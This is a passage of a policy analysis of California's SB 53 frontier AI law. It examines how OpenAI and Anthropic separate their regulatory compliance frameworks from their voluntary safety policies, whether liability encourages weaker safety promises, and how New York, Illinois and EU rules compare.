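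The final provisions of SB 53 preserve existing legal rights and remedies, so a developer can't defend itself against an unfairness claim simply by showing that it followed its framework.

### One document for regulators, another for decisions

The Midas Project's February complaint relied on the Preparedness Framework, which OpenAI uses to decide on releases. In its reported answer, OpenAI disputed the meaning of the clause but not that the law covered it. In May, OpenAI published a separate *Frontier Governance Framework* for regulators.

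Anthropic had already made a similar split. It published a Frontier Compliance Framework for SB 53 in December 2025 and kept its Responsible Scaling Policy as a voluntary document.

There are decent reasons to do this. Regulators need particular subjects covered in particular terms, while engineers need instructions they can use. A voluntary policy can also go further than the law requires, and a company may write it more candidly if ambitious statements don't expose the company to fines.

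The drawback is that California may no longer be able to enforce the most informative promises. If OpenAI again released a model without a safeguard that appears only in the Preparedness Framework, the state's options would depend on what else OpenAI had done.

If OpenAI said nothing about the safeguard, it could argue that it had broken only a voluntary policy, whereas SB 53 penalises failures to follow the governance framework. If it claimed to have followed the Preparedness Framework, that claim could be illegal, because the ban on misleading statements covers everything a developer says about managing catastrophic risk. If customers had relied on the promise, the state could try to sue under the Unfair Competition Law.

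OpenAI's argument in the first case might fail. SB 53 defines a framework as "documented technical and organizational protocols to manage, assess, and mitigate catastrophic risks", and the Preparedness Framework fits that description rather well. A court might decide that a document's content matters more than its label, and OpenAI would then have to comply with both.

Until a court decides, readers should check which document contains a promise, especially a promise to stop work, before calling it legally binding. OpenAI's commitment to halt development at the Critical level is in the Preparedness Framework, so the state could fine OpenAI for breaking it only if the governance framework repeats the commitment or a court treats both documents as binding.

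### Whether liability makes developers promise less

SB 53 gives developers a reason to promise fewer safeguards, because a developer may have to pay a penalty for failing to apply a safeguard it promised, but not for one it never promised. A careful lawyer would therefore advise a company to keep its safety plan short. Tyler Johnston, the founder of the Midas Project, described how little the law requires: "basically just adopt a voluntary safety plan of your choice", be honest about it, and change it as needed.

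The separate compliance documents are consistent with this worry, but they don't prove it. Google DeepMind and xAI also weakened their commitments in 2025, when no such law was in force. Anthropic removed its promise to pause in February 2026, a month after SB 53 took effect, but Holden Karnofsky had begun pushing for the change in February 2025, seven months before the governor signed the law. SB 53 therefore can't have started the process, though it may have strengthened the case for the change inside Anthropic.

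The small fine also makes a strong effect less likely. A company that spends billions of dollars on training has little reason to rewrite its whole safety policy to avoid a $1 million penalty, and little financial reason to keep an expensive promise. A much larger fine would make developers follow their frameworks more closely, but it would also give them more reason to remove commitments from them first.

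The lawsuit partly corrects this problem. If a court can find unsafe testing unlawful even when the developer broke no promise, a developer gains much less by promising nothing. It might even want a detailed framework, to show a judge that it took care.

But the lawsuit also uses public assurances as evidence. The advocacy groups go further and quote the companies' warnings, including Dario Amodei's estimate of a roughly 25% chance that AI goes "really, really badly" and a statement in Anthropic's stock market filing that the insurance industry may be unable to cover a catastrophe. A developer that had kept quiet about the dangers would have given them less to quote. Because the public needs to hear these warnings, discouraging them seems a worse side effect than encouraging shorter frameworks.

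Even if a large developer leaves a promise out of its framework, SB 53 requires it to publish a summary of its risk assessments and their results with every new model, and forbids it from misleading readers about the risk. The remaining problem is that the developer chooses which tests to run and how much detail to include in the summary.

### New York, Illinois and the European Union

Lawmakers can avoid much of this problem by setting duties that don't depend on what a developer has chosen to write.

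New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. It resembles SB 53 but gives developers 72 hours to report a safety incident, while California normally allows 15 days. It also raises the maximum fine to $3 million for repeat violations and creates an office within the state's financial regulator to oversee developers. The shorter deadline helps only if the incident meets the law's definition, and California's law has the same difficulty with losses of control.

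Illinois will require independent audits from 2028. California requires developers to describe how they use outside assessors, but not to hire any. An auditor could check whether a company had applied a promised safeguard, which the Midas Project could only infer from a system card. But audits won't fix a weak framework if the auditor checks only whether the company followed it.

The European Union's AI Act goes furthest. It presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of California's threshold. The developer of such a model has to evaluate it, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. The Act itself imposes these duties, so a developer can't remove them by editing its framework. Deciding how much risk reduction is enough still takes judgement, but the company's judgement is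 no longer final.

Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to enforce these rules. It can demand documents, evaluate models itself, and require developers to restrict or withdraw them. It can also fine a developer up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.
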